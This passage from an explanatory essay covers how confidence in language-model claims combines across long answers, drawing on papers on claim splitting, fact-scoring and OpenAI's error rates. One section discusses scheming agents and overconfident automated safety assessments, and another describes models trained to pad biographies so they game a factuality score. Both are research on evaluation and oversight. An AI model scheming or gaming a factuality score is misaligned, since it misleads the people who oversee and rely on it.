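The constant $\lambda$ determines how quickly doubt about earlier claims decays. The model's answer about Rory Byrne described him as an architect. When the model was asked separately for his profession, its answers were "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice, so the doubt about this first claim was 0.83. The doubt about the second claim was 0.60. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for illustration, the first claim would add 0.50 to the second claim's doubt, bringing it to 1.10, and about 0.31 to the third's.

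A total of 1.10 can't be a probability. IUQ ranks claims, but its scores would need recalibration before anyone could average or multiply them as confidences.

IUQ combines this total with the share of sampled answers that support the claim. The published formula for uncertainty multiplies the two, which would make a claim with more support more uncertain. This contradicts the accompanying explanation, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

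Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact questions. Averaged over six models from 2024 and 2025, agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.833 on the biographies and 0.723 on LongFact. IUQ raised these to 0.864 and 0.740. The next table separates the effect of the questions from the effect of carrying doubt forward, averaged over the four models with results for both.

| Method | Biographies: AUROC | LongFact: AUROC |
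| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement alone | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| With separate questions | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| With questions and fading doubt | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| With questions and doubt that never fades | 0.812 | 0.727 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking about each claim out of context. Carrying doubt forward adds only 0.007 on the biographies and 0.005 on LongFact, and carrying it forward without letting it fade makes the results worse overall. Such small differences could easily be noise. The confidence intervals that Fan and colleagues report for a related measure match those calculated by treating all 4,759 GPT-4o claims on the biographies as independent, although the claims come from 235 answers about 50 people.

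The IUQ paper also tests a reversed version of the method, which checks the new answers against later claims instead of earlier ones. The reversed version had a lower AUROC than IUQ in 11 of 12 comparisons, which the paper takes as evidence that models fabricate claims to fit the preceding text. But IUQ also checks the new answers against the claim itself, and the reversed version does not. This difference could account for some or all of the lower AUROC.

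Separate questioning also misses some errors. One award invented for Byrne received a doubt of only 0.28 because the new answers named other architecture awards, which didn't contradict the claim, since a person can have several. Few of the sampled answers mentioned the invented award, so low agreement exposed the error that the questions had missed. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than an earlier method that compares claims across several answers.

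### Ten papers that share an assumption

The same arithmetic applies to combining research findings. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (defined in the paper as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

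In their example, the agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, the remaining risk would be low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading. An assessment that treats the papers as independent is then overconfident, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

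Correlation between errors makes it more likely that all the claims in a set are true, and also more likely that all of them are false. The first effect matters to an editor who needs every one of ten claims to be right, and it is why assuming independence made the all-true probability too low in the ten-claim example. The second matters to someone relying on ten papers for the same conclusion, who is protected as long as some of them are sound. In the ten-claim example, the probability that all ten are false rises from one in ten billion under independence to about one in 500 at a correlation of 0.3.

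Bowkis and colleagues trace the shared errors to three sources. The agents have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the research relies on common methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be more correlated than human research because of the shared weights and training data, and harder to untangle because there will be more of it. They argue for this but don't measure the correlation in any body of research.

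They also warn that a group of findings can be related even if no two of them are. For example, suppose two independent claims each have a probability of 0.5, and a third is true exactly when the first two are both true or both false. Any two of the three claims are independent, so checking pairs would not reveal the relationship, but the probability that all three are true is 0.25, twice the 0.125 obtained by multiplying their probabilities.

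Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but it would require trusting the agent that selects them. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also propose testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, to see whether they can combine related probabilities correctly.

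## Claims that imply, repeat or contradict one another

How often a model's errors occur together has to be measured, but some relations between claims follow from their meaning alone. If the chemist was born in Vienna, she was born in Austria and not in Zurich. These relations restrict which confidences make sense, and they affect both the mean and the product of the confidences.

### A claim that follows from another

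One claim entails another if it can't be true unless the other is true too. If claim A entails claim B, then

$$P(B) \ge P(A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)$$

The confidences in the chemist's answer satisfy the first condition, with 0.80 for Vienna and 0.85 for Austria. They leave three possibilities: she was born in Vienna (0.80), elsewhere in Austria (0.05) or outside Austria (0.15). Both claims are true only in the first case, so the probability that both are true is 0.80. Multiplying their confidences gives 0.68, which is too low because multiplication assumes the claims are independent, and anyone born in Vienna was also born in Austria.

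Leaving out the entailed claim removes this error:

| | All five claims | Without "born in Austria" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Lower limit on the all-true probability | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Upper limit on the all-true probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The probability that every claim is true doesn't change, since the four remaining claims are all true exactly when the original five are. If those four are independent, it is 0.39. The lower limit rises because it no longer counts the 0.15 chance of a birth outside Austria twice, once as an error about Vienna and once about Austria.

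Nested claims, like the three about the Apollo 11 astronaut, cause the same error. If their confidences are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, from the least to the most detailed, the product is 0.83. But the most detailed claim entails the other two, so the confidence that all three are true should be 0.90. This is the minimum of the three confidences, which is usually only an upper limit but is exact here.

### Saying the same thing again

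A claim and its paraphrase entail each other, so repeating a claim adds no information, but it does change the mean confidence. Four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.61. If the model paraphrases the first claim three times, the mean rises to 0.76. The product of the confidences falls from 0.12 to 0.10, although the probability that all the claims are true stays the same.

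A calibration test wouldn't catch this. The verdicts repeat along with the confidences, so the expected fraction of true claims among the seven really is 0.76. The score is right for the list of claims but describes the answer poorly, because the answer contains one solid fact and three claims that are as likely to be false as true. A response-level score therefore depends on how finely the answer was split into claims, and two scores are comparable only if their answers were split in comparable ways.

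Repetition also affects claim-level calibration. In a pool of claims from many answers, a fact stated four times is counted four times, so a model can lower its ECE by repeating claims for which its confidence happens to be accurate.

### Six ways to split the same biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the method of splitting text into claims matters. They used six methods to split the 6,000 biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore project, then judged all the resulting claims with the same automatic checker. The last column of the table shows how many of the claims followed from their source sentences.

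| How the text was split | Claims per biography | FActScore | Claims that follow from the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with very finely split examples | 43.5 | 33.0% | 96.0% |
| Prompt that asks for as many claims as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% | 97.2% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 97.2% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 93.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 98.1% |
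| Grammar-based program | 33.2 | 24.1% | 86.0% |

The number of claims had little effect on the score on average. The finest prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but the score was the same. The grammar-based program scored low at least partly because it produced bad claims. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to support.

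However, individual models' scores varied more across the five prompts than the averages did. GPT-4's ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT by 3.9 percentage points with the finest prompt but trailed it by 0.4 with the coarsest, so the choice of prompt can change which model looks more accurate.

Wanner and colleagues also found that FActScore's prompt, given a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, produced many claims that repeated an earlier one and added a detail. They attribute this repetition to the worked examples in the prompt. Entailed claims are therefore common in published data.

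*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested whether it helps to count repeated information only once. TriQua splits a text into facts, each with a core relation and optional qualifiers such as a time or a place, and counts each core and each qualifier as one unit. If a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may attach the club to both trophies, which makes four units for three pieces of information. It therefore merges the duplicates before calculating the share of units that are supported.

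Merging brought the scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies closer to human scores with all five models that the paper used for splitting and checking, but it reduced the average error of 0.08 to 0.09 by only 0.003 to 0.006. The human scores are also an imperfect reference because they use FActScore's claims, which may themselves repeat information.

### Removing claims that add nothing

Repetition matters more when someone exploits it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is human. Their method, Core, selects claims after the split and before the check. With $x_i = 1$ if it keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it drops it, Core solves

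$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if either of claims } i \text{ and } j \text{ entails the other}$$

A further condition limits the share of claims that don't follow from the original text. The weight $w_i$ measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject, such as that she is a person and exists:

$$w_i = -\log P(\text{claim } i \mid \text{trivial facts})$$

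"Born in Vienna" is more surprising than "born in Austria", so Core would keep the first claim and drop the second. If the claims had equal weights, it could keep either.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies consisting of obvious or repetitive statements.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
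| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive statements | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, texts by GPT-2 that contained almost no information could outscore ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B, but none of the manipulated texts did so with Core. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repetitive sentences. The padded texts could get a higher FActScore than the originals without Core, but not with it. Scores based on three different entailment models correlated at 0.98 or higher, so the method isn't sensitive to the choice of model.

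Removing duplicates can't explain the whole drop from 78.0% to 21.9%. Core also removes claims that follow from the trivial facts, and the specific claims that remain are presumably mostly false. The experiment shows that Core resists manipulation, but without human scores for comparison, it can't show that 21.9% is the right score. Core also lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

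Dropping entailed claims can also hide how wrong an answer is. Suppose everything in the chemist's answer except her birthplace is right. If she was born in Salzburg, four of the five original claims are true, and if she was born in Zurich, only three are. Without the claim that she was born in Austria, the score is three out of four in both cases, so getting only the city wrong counts the same as getting the country wrong too.

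Core uses verdicts, but one could make the same selection before averaging confidences. In the example with three repetitions, this would lower the mean from 0.76 back to 0.61.

### Claims that can't both be true

Suppose the model writes that the chemist was born in Vienna and, two paragraphs later, that she was born in Zurich. At most one of these claims can be true, so

$$P(A) + P(B) \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) = 0$$

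If the right confidences for two contradictory claims are 0.60 and 0.30, their mean of 0.45 is still the correct expected fraction true. But the probability that both are true is 0, while the product of their confidences is 0.18 and the minimum is 0.30. One contradiction makes the all-true probability of an entire answer 0, regardless of the answer's length or the reliability of its other claims. With eight further claims at 0.95, the mean of all ten would be 0.85, which would not show a reader that the answer contains a contradiction.

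A model can also earn credit for contradictory claims even if it can't tell which is true. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text claiming that a coin lands heads and that it lands tails. One of the two claims must be true, so the text scores 50%. If the list of claims also includes the combined claim that the coin lands both heads and tails, the score falls to 0. Core keeps only the combined claim, because no claim is more surprising than an impossible one. This works only if the splitter produces the combined claim.

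Confidences are coherent if they satisfy all such constraints. Coherence is easier to test than calibration because the test requires no verdicts. If a model gives Vienna a confidence of 0.70 and Zurich 0.50, we know that at least one of these is too high without looking up where the chemist was born.

Coherence and calibration do not guarantee each other. A model that gives both Vienna and Austria a confidence of 0.99 is coherent, but badly wrong if she was Swiss. Now suppose every claim in a pool has a confidence of 0.60. Half of the claims come in incompatible pairs with exactly one true claim per pair, and 70% of the other half are true. Then 60% of the whole pool is true, so the pool is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is incoherent because its two confidences add up to 1.20.

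Incoherent confidences can be repaired by moving them to the nearest coherent values, which for 0.70 and 0.50 are 0.60 and 0.40. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors before and after the repair.

| Where she was really born | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Zurich | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Somewhere else | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The repaired confidences have a lower error wherever she was born, and therefore a better Brier score. This holds for any set of incoherent confidences, including those that violate entailment. For example, if a model gives Vienna 0.85 and Austria 0.70, changing both to 0.775 reduces the total error in every possible case. However, the repair doesn't show which confidence was wrong. In the example with Zurich, if 0.70 was right for Vienna and only the confidence in Zurich was too high, the repair makes the confidence in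 Vienna worse while reducing the total error.

Some confidence scores, such as the agreement score in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, are coherent by construction if the model judging support makes no mistakes. Every further answer that supports Vienna also supports Austria, so Austria's share of supporting answers can't be lower. No answer supports both Vienna and Zurich unless it contradicts itself, so their shares can't add up to more than 1. The average entailment probabilities that Bouchard and colleagues use have a weaker guarantee of coherence, because each claim's probability is estimated separately and the estimates can break these constraints. Asking a model to rate each claim by itself doesn't guarantee coherence.

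These constraints don't apply to scores that aren't probabilities. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) links claims to the sampled answers that entail them and calculates each claim's uncertainty from its position in the resulting network. The paper describes its scores as relative uncertainty rather than probabilities of being correct, so the scores of incompatible claims need not add up to any particular total.

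### One name, several people

Claims can also contradict each other without appearing to. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley, generated by Llama-2-13b-chat, that gives his birth year as 1936 and his year of death as 1970. Wikipedia supports both claims, but the birth year is that of a swimmer and the year of death is that of a man in American football with the same name. The biography's FActScore is 100%, although it describes a person who never existed.

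Considered separately, "a Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "a Dick Hanley died in 1970" are compatible, and each should get a confidence near 1. But any reader would assume they describe the same man, and in that case they can't both be true. Their confidences then can't add up to more than 1, and the all-true probability is 0.

The corrected score, D-FActScore, has three steps. It sorts the claims into groups that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the list of claims, $\mathcal{A}_g$ for the claims in group $g$ and $C_g$ for the page that matches it,

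$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{g} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_g} \mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is supported by } C_g\}$$

Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge people who share a name. They collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. For each name, a model wrote a biography from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies per model. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think the text was about and how many it was about.

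| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made that clear. Llama nearly always presented a single person, even when it drew on several. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary score because it copied sentences accurately from the passages, but it scored lower than Tulu on the corrected one. On an automatic version of the score, covering all 500 names, Llama-2-70b-chat scored only 0.4 to 2.4 points higher than the 13b model, depending on the examples in the prompt.

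The automatic version ranked the three models in the table correctly but scored them 4 to 8 points too high. All of these models date from 2023, and the names were chosen to be ambiguous, so the results don't show how common merging is in everyday use. But they show how much a calibration test depends on the verdicts. If Llama had given every claim a confidence of 0.95, it would look almost perfectly calibrated under the ordinary verdicts but overconfident by 0.17 under the corrected ones.

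D-FActScore gives somewhat inflated scores because it checks each group of claims against whichever person matches it best. If four of five claims are about the footballer, the text scores 80%, even if the user wanted to know about the swimmer.

### Judging a claim alone or in context

The Hanley biography suggests that a claim needs its context. Liu and colleagues, who introduced TriQua, give the simpler example that France had 64.5 million inhabitants as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the date and the exclusion, nobody can tell whether "France has a population of 64.5 million" is true. But if one claim includes all the details, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua counts the population, the date and the exclusion as three units, so an answer with the wrong year loses only a third of the credit.

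*The Warrant Gap* (2026) also argues that neither very small nor very large claims are ideal, and it tests a procedure that rechecks each small claim with the full original statement as context.

Another solution is to rewrite claims so that they stand alone, for example by replacing "she" with the chemist's name. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several procedures with claims that people had written for 635 sentences. Rewriting each sentence before splitting it gave the best match. However, rewriting can also make claims less faithful to the original text. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore, an older method that includes context in each claim. More of VeriScore's claims could stand alone (98.0% against 95.4% on LongFact, as judged by one model), but fewer followed from the original text (97.0% against 98.5%). A manual check found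 that VeriScore sometimes added details, so a confidence assigned to such a claim applies to something the model never wrote.

One can also leave the claim unchanged and show the surrounding text when asking for a confidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the two approaches, using the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked about a claim. The table shows the ECE. WildHallu is a set of subjects from real conversations with chatbots.

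| Model | Biographies: alone | Biographies: in context | LongFact: alone | LongFact: in context | WildHallu: alone | WildHallu: in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.143 | 0.119 | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.302 | 0.248 | 0.204 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.293 | 0.265 | 0.161 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.172 |

Context lowered the ECE in eight of the nine comparisons. It also raised the AUROC in seven and left it unchanged in the other two, so the models ranked their claims better. Even with context, they were far from calibrated.

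Showing a model the context of a claim may bias it toward what it has already written. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when they were presented in isolation, and most of the improvement from IUQ came from asking about claims separately from the original text. A sensible compromise may be to supply the details that identify a claim, such as the person, date and place, while hiding the other claims. A question about Dick Hanley, for example, would have to specify the swimmer or the footballer.

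A confidence used in a response-level score should be about the claim as it stands in the answer, whatever method is used to ask for it. If the two claims about Hanley were each judged alone, their mean confidence would be close to 1, although only one of them can be true of the man described.

Some errors are in the connection between claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link is false, and splitting the sentence into two facts removes that link. A splitter could list the link as a third claim. That claim would entail the other two, so its confidence could be no higher than theirs, and the probability that all three are true would equal the probability that the third is true.

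Short statements may be better checked whole than split into parts. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on statements that came with the evidence needed to check them. Judging each statement whole gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86.2% with one model and 87.6% with another, compared with 85.9% and 83.5% for TriQua. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected a statement if any part was rejected, so it rejected too many true statements. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true parts, independently of each other, it will reject a true statement with five parts about 14% of the time.

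## Why each claim can be probable and the whole answer improbable

An answer can easily contain an error even if every claim in it is very likely true and no two of them conflict. Philosophers have discussed the same problem since David Makinson published *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). In the paradox, an author writes in her preface that some mistakes surely remain in the book. She believes this, and she also believes every statement in the chapters that follow.

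### An author who expects to be wrong

Makinson's author isn't careless. Readers found errors in her earlier books, in statements she had been just as sure of, so she has good evidence that the new book contains some too. Four premises, each reasonable by itself, produce the paradox:

1. The author rationally believes each of the book's statements, $s_1$ to $s_n$.
2. She also rationally believes that at least one of them is false.
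3. Anyone who rationally believes two things can rationally believe their conjunction, the single claim that both are true.
4. Nobody can rationally believe a contradiction.

By applying the third premise repeatedly, she goes from believing each statement to believing that the whole book is true. Applying it once more combines this belief with the one in the preface, so she believes that the book both does and doesn't contain an error. Anyone who keeps the fourth premise has to give up one of the others.

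Makinson argued that the author is rational even though her beliefs are inconsistent. Her beliefs about the $n$ statements and the preface can't all be true, whether or not she combines them, and she can see this.

The probabilistic reply is to reject the third premise. Suppose that believing a statement means having at least 0.99 confidence in it, and that the book contains 500 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so the author should be 99.3% confident that the book contains an error. All 501 beliefs meet the threshold, and holding them together breaks no rule of probability. The conjunction of the 500 statements doesn't meet it, because each added statement is another chance to be wrong.

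This reply doesn't excuse every inconsistency. If $k$ statements can't all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Their average probability of being true is therefore at most $(k-1)/k$. This limit is 0.5 for two incompatible birthplaces, so nobody should believe both, but it is 0.998 for the 501 beliefs about the book.

Defenders of the third premise object that much of reasoning consists of putting beliefs together. A reader who believes that the chemist was born in 1934 and won her prize in 1971 should be able to conclude that she was 36 or 37 when she won. If someone may believe each premise without believing both together, it is unclear why accepting the premises of a valid argument commits anyone to its conclusion. Mark Kaplan argues in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996) that criticism would suffer too, because showing that someone's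 claims together lead to an absurdity has little force if that person may accept each claim without accepting the combination.

Anyone who keeps the third premise must explain what the author gets wrong. In *A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?* (2014), Hannes Leitgeb suggests that publishing a book commits her only to believing that the great majority of its statements are true, which is compatible with saying in the preface that the book contains errors.

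The probabilistic side can keep a weaker form of deduction. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Two premises at 0.95 therefore guarantee a conclusion at 0.90 or more, but with twenty such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. The guarantee weakens as premises are added, which seems about right when the premises are uncertain.

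Roy Sorensen describes a harder case in *Epistemic Paradoxes*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A logic student has to pick 100 truths from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each answer but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, the student believes a contradiction, since nothing else on the list is false. If none is wrong, the belief that there is a mistake is itself a contradiction, because it denies that a set of logical truths are all true. Either way, the student believes a contradiction, and the argument does not use the third premise.

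Standard probability theory doesn't help the student much, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. But someone who hasn't checked whether 9677 is prime can reasonably have 0.9 confidence that it is, and a calibration test can include such claims like any others.

The dispute is about all-or-nothing belief, so it mostly doesn't affect a method that only reports confidences. It matters again when a system prints every claim with confidence above 0.95 and drops the rest. Readers will naturally combine the printed claims, and the threshold doesn't guarantee that the combination is also more than 0.95 probable.

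### How fast length uses up certainty

If an answer makes $n$ independent claims, each with confidence $c$, the probability that all of them are true is $c^n$. The table shows how this probability falls as the number of claims grows, and how high the confidence in each claim must be to keep it at 0.90.

| Claims in the answer | All true at 0.95 each | All true at 0.99 each | All true at 0.998 each | Needed per claim for 0.90 |
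| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.990 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

If each of 50 claims has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.61. Raising that to 0.90 requires a probability of about 0.998 per claim, or one false claim in 475. For an answer with $n$ claims, the share that can be false at this 0.90 target is roughly $0.105/n$, so doubling the number of claims halves the permitted share. Few readers would notice from any single claim that accuracy had dropped from 99% to 98%, but the probability that a 50-claim answer is entirely true would drop from 0.61 to 0.36.

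The accuracy needed to make long answers reliably error-free is hard to confirm. Suppose someone checks 1,000 independent claims and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and at that rate only 86% of 50-claim answers would be error-free.

These numbers assume that the claims are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 in the beta-binomial model from the ten-claim example, 50 claims at 0.99 would all be true with a probability of about 0.93, so a long answer made of probable claims can still be probable as a whole. The author in Makinson's example doesn't need to assume independence, because she has learned directly from corrections to her earlier books how often a whole book is free of errors.

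### Fewer false claims, nearly as many flawed answers

OpenAI has published error rates for both claims and whole answers. These rates measure accuracy rather than calibration, since they don't take the models' confidence into account, but they show the effect of length on real systems. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), error rates are far lower for claims than for answers because most answers contain many claims. With web search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2's answers contained errors, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. If each answer had eight claims with independent errors, an answer error rate of 6.1% would mean that 0.8% of the claims were false.

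In March 2026, OpenAI reported that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The announcement gives no absolute rates, but the gap between the two percentages helps to estimate them. If answers contain $\lambda$ false claims on average, and the errors are independent and individually rare, the probability of at least one is about $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. The table shows how this probability changes when an equally verbose model makes 33% fewer false claims.

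| False claims per earlier answer | Earlier answers with an error | Later answers with an error | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 63% | 49% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 63% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 3% |

When false claims are rare, removing one usually leaves an answer with no others, so the two improvements are almost equal, but when an answer contains several, some usually remain. A drop of 18% corresponds to about 1.5 false claims per GPT-5.2 answer. That rate is believable for prompts chosen because a model had already got something wrong, though it would be alarming for ordinary questions.

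Other explanations fit as well. Some of them follow from an identity that holds whether or not errors are independent, since both sides equal the average number of false claims per answer:

$$\text{share of claims false} \times \text{claims per answer} = \text{share of answers flawed} \times \text{false claims per flawed answer}$$

If the number of claims per answer stayed the same, the average number of false claims per answer fell to 0.67 of its earlier value, and the share of flawed answers fell to 0.82 of its earlier value. The average number of false claims per flawed answer must then have fallen to 0.67/0.82, or about 0.82, of its earlier value. Suppose 200 of 1,000 earlier answers had three false claims each, and 164 of 1,000 later ones had 2.45 on average. These numbers fit OpenAI's percentages with an average of only 0.6 false claims per earlier answer, because the errors are concentrated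 in a fifth of those answers.

GPT-5.4 may also have written longer answers. If it made 22% more claims per answer, its flawed answers would have had as many false claims as before. The evidence on length is contradictory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters on HealthBench, a test made of health conversations, compared with 2,676 for GPT-5.2. Seven weeks later, after changing its implementation of the test, OpenAI published averages of 2,275 for GPT-5.4 and 2,645 for GPT-5.2. Neither pair of averages is for the prompts with flagged errors, and both count characters rather than claims.

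### When the answers get longer

The newer averages come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which also reports a wider example of the same gap. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

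Taken literally, the wording means that the share of true claims rose by a factor of 1.23, which is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were true. OpenAI probably means that claims were 23% less likely to be false, as in the GPT-5.4 announcement.

On that reading, length is a plausible explanation. With answers of equal length and independent errors, a 23% improvement per claim shrinks to 3% per answer only if GPT-5.4's answers averaged about 3.9 false claims and 98% of the answers contained at least one. But the same kind of calculation gave only about one false claim per answer for GPT-5.4. If that figure also holds for these prompts, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 23% more claims per answer to match the reported numbers. Its HealthBench answers were hardly longer than GPT-5.4's (2,313 characters against 2,275), though they were 15% longer on a version of the test for clinicians.

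A longer answer with the same number of mistakes isn't necessarily worse. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer, one of them false, and GPT-5.5 made 12.6, of which 7.7% were false. False claims per answer would barely change, from 1 to 0.97, while true claims would rise from 9 to 11.6. A student might be glad of the extra material, but an editor who needs a text with no errors would see almost no improvement.

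### Counting only the major errors

In August 2025, GPT-5 improved more on whole answers than on individual claims. A grading model with web access checked answers to prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The first three columns of figures are from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that errors are independent and answers are of equal length.

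| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The model gpt-5-thinking has nearly the same error rate for answers as for claims, even though it makes more than seven claims per answer, because the two rates cover different errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the claim rate includes minor and major errors, while the answer rate includes only answers with at least one major error. Getting the chemist's birth year slightly wrong would presumably raise the claim rate but not the answer rate.

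The difference in counting also affects comparisons between models. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, the model it replaced, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the reductions were 26% and 44%. If both rates counted the same errors, and errors were independent and answers equally long, the percentage reduction for answers could not exceed the reduction for claims. The GPT-5 models made slightly fewer claims, but this isn't enough to explain the result. The last column accounts for the number of claims, and its drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is 58%, well short of 78%.

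Milder errors are a more likely explanation. If major errors were also independent, they would make up about one in seven of gpt-5-thinking's false claims and roughly one in five of the other three models' false claims. More clustering of major errors in the same responses could also have contributed, and the published rates aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The absolute error rates may be inaccurate, because the grader and human reviewers agreed on only 75% of claims. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader was usually the one that had correctly spotted an error. This suggests that the grader misses few errors, but it is weaker evidence that the grader rarely rejects true claims. If it wrongly rejected one true claim in twenty, that alone would produce a measured error rate of nearly 5%, which is higher than the 4.5% reported for gpt-5-thinking. Comparisons between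 models are more reliable, as long as the grader is equally accurate on each model's claims.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same two measures, and the answer error rate is again the share of answers with at least one major error. The 93.9% of answers "without errors" in the product announcement may therefore include some with minor errors, though OpenAI doesn't specify this there. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI refers to any error or simply a factual error, rather than a major error, so the gaps between their claim and answer error rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

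On public test questions, OpenAI followed the original benchmarks and reported only claim-level rates for GPT-5. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, about 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false on the biography prompts from FActScore, which matches the 0.99 probability per claim used in the length calculation. If errors were independent, a 50-claim biography at that rate would have a 39% chance of containing at least one, which few readers would guess from a chart showing 1%.

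### Answer-level measures in later system cards

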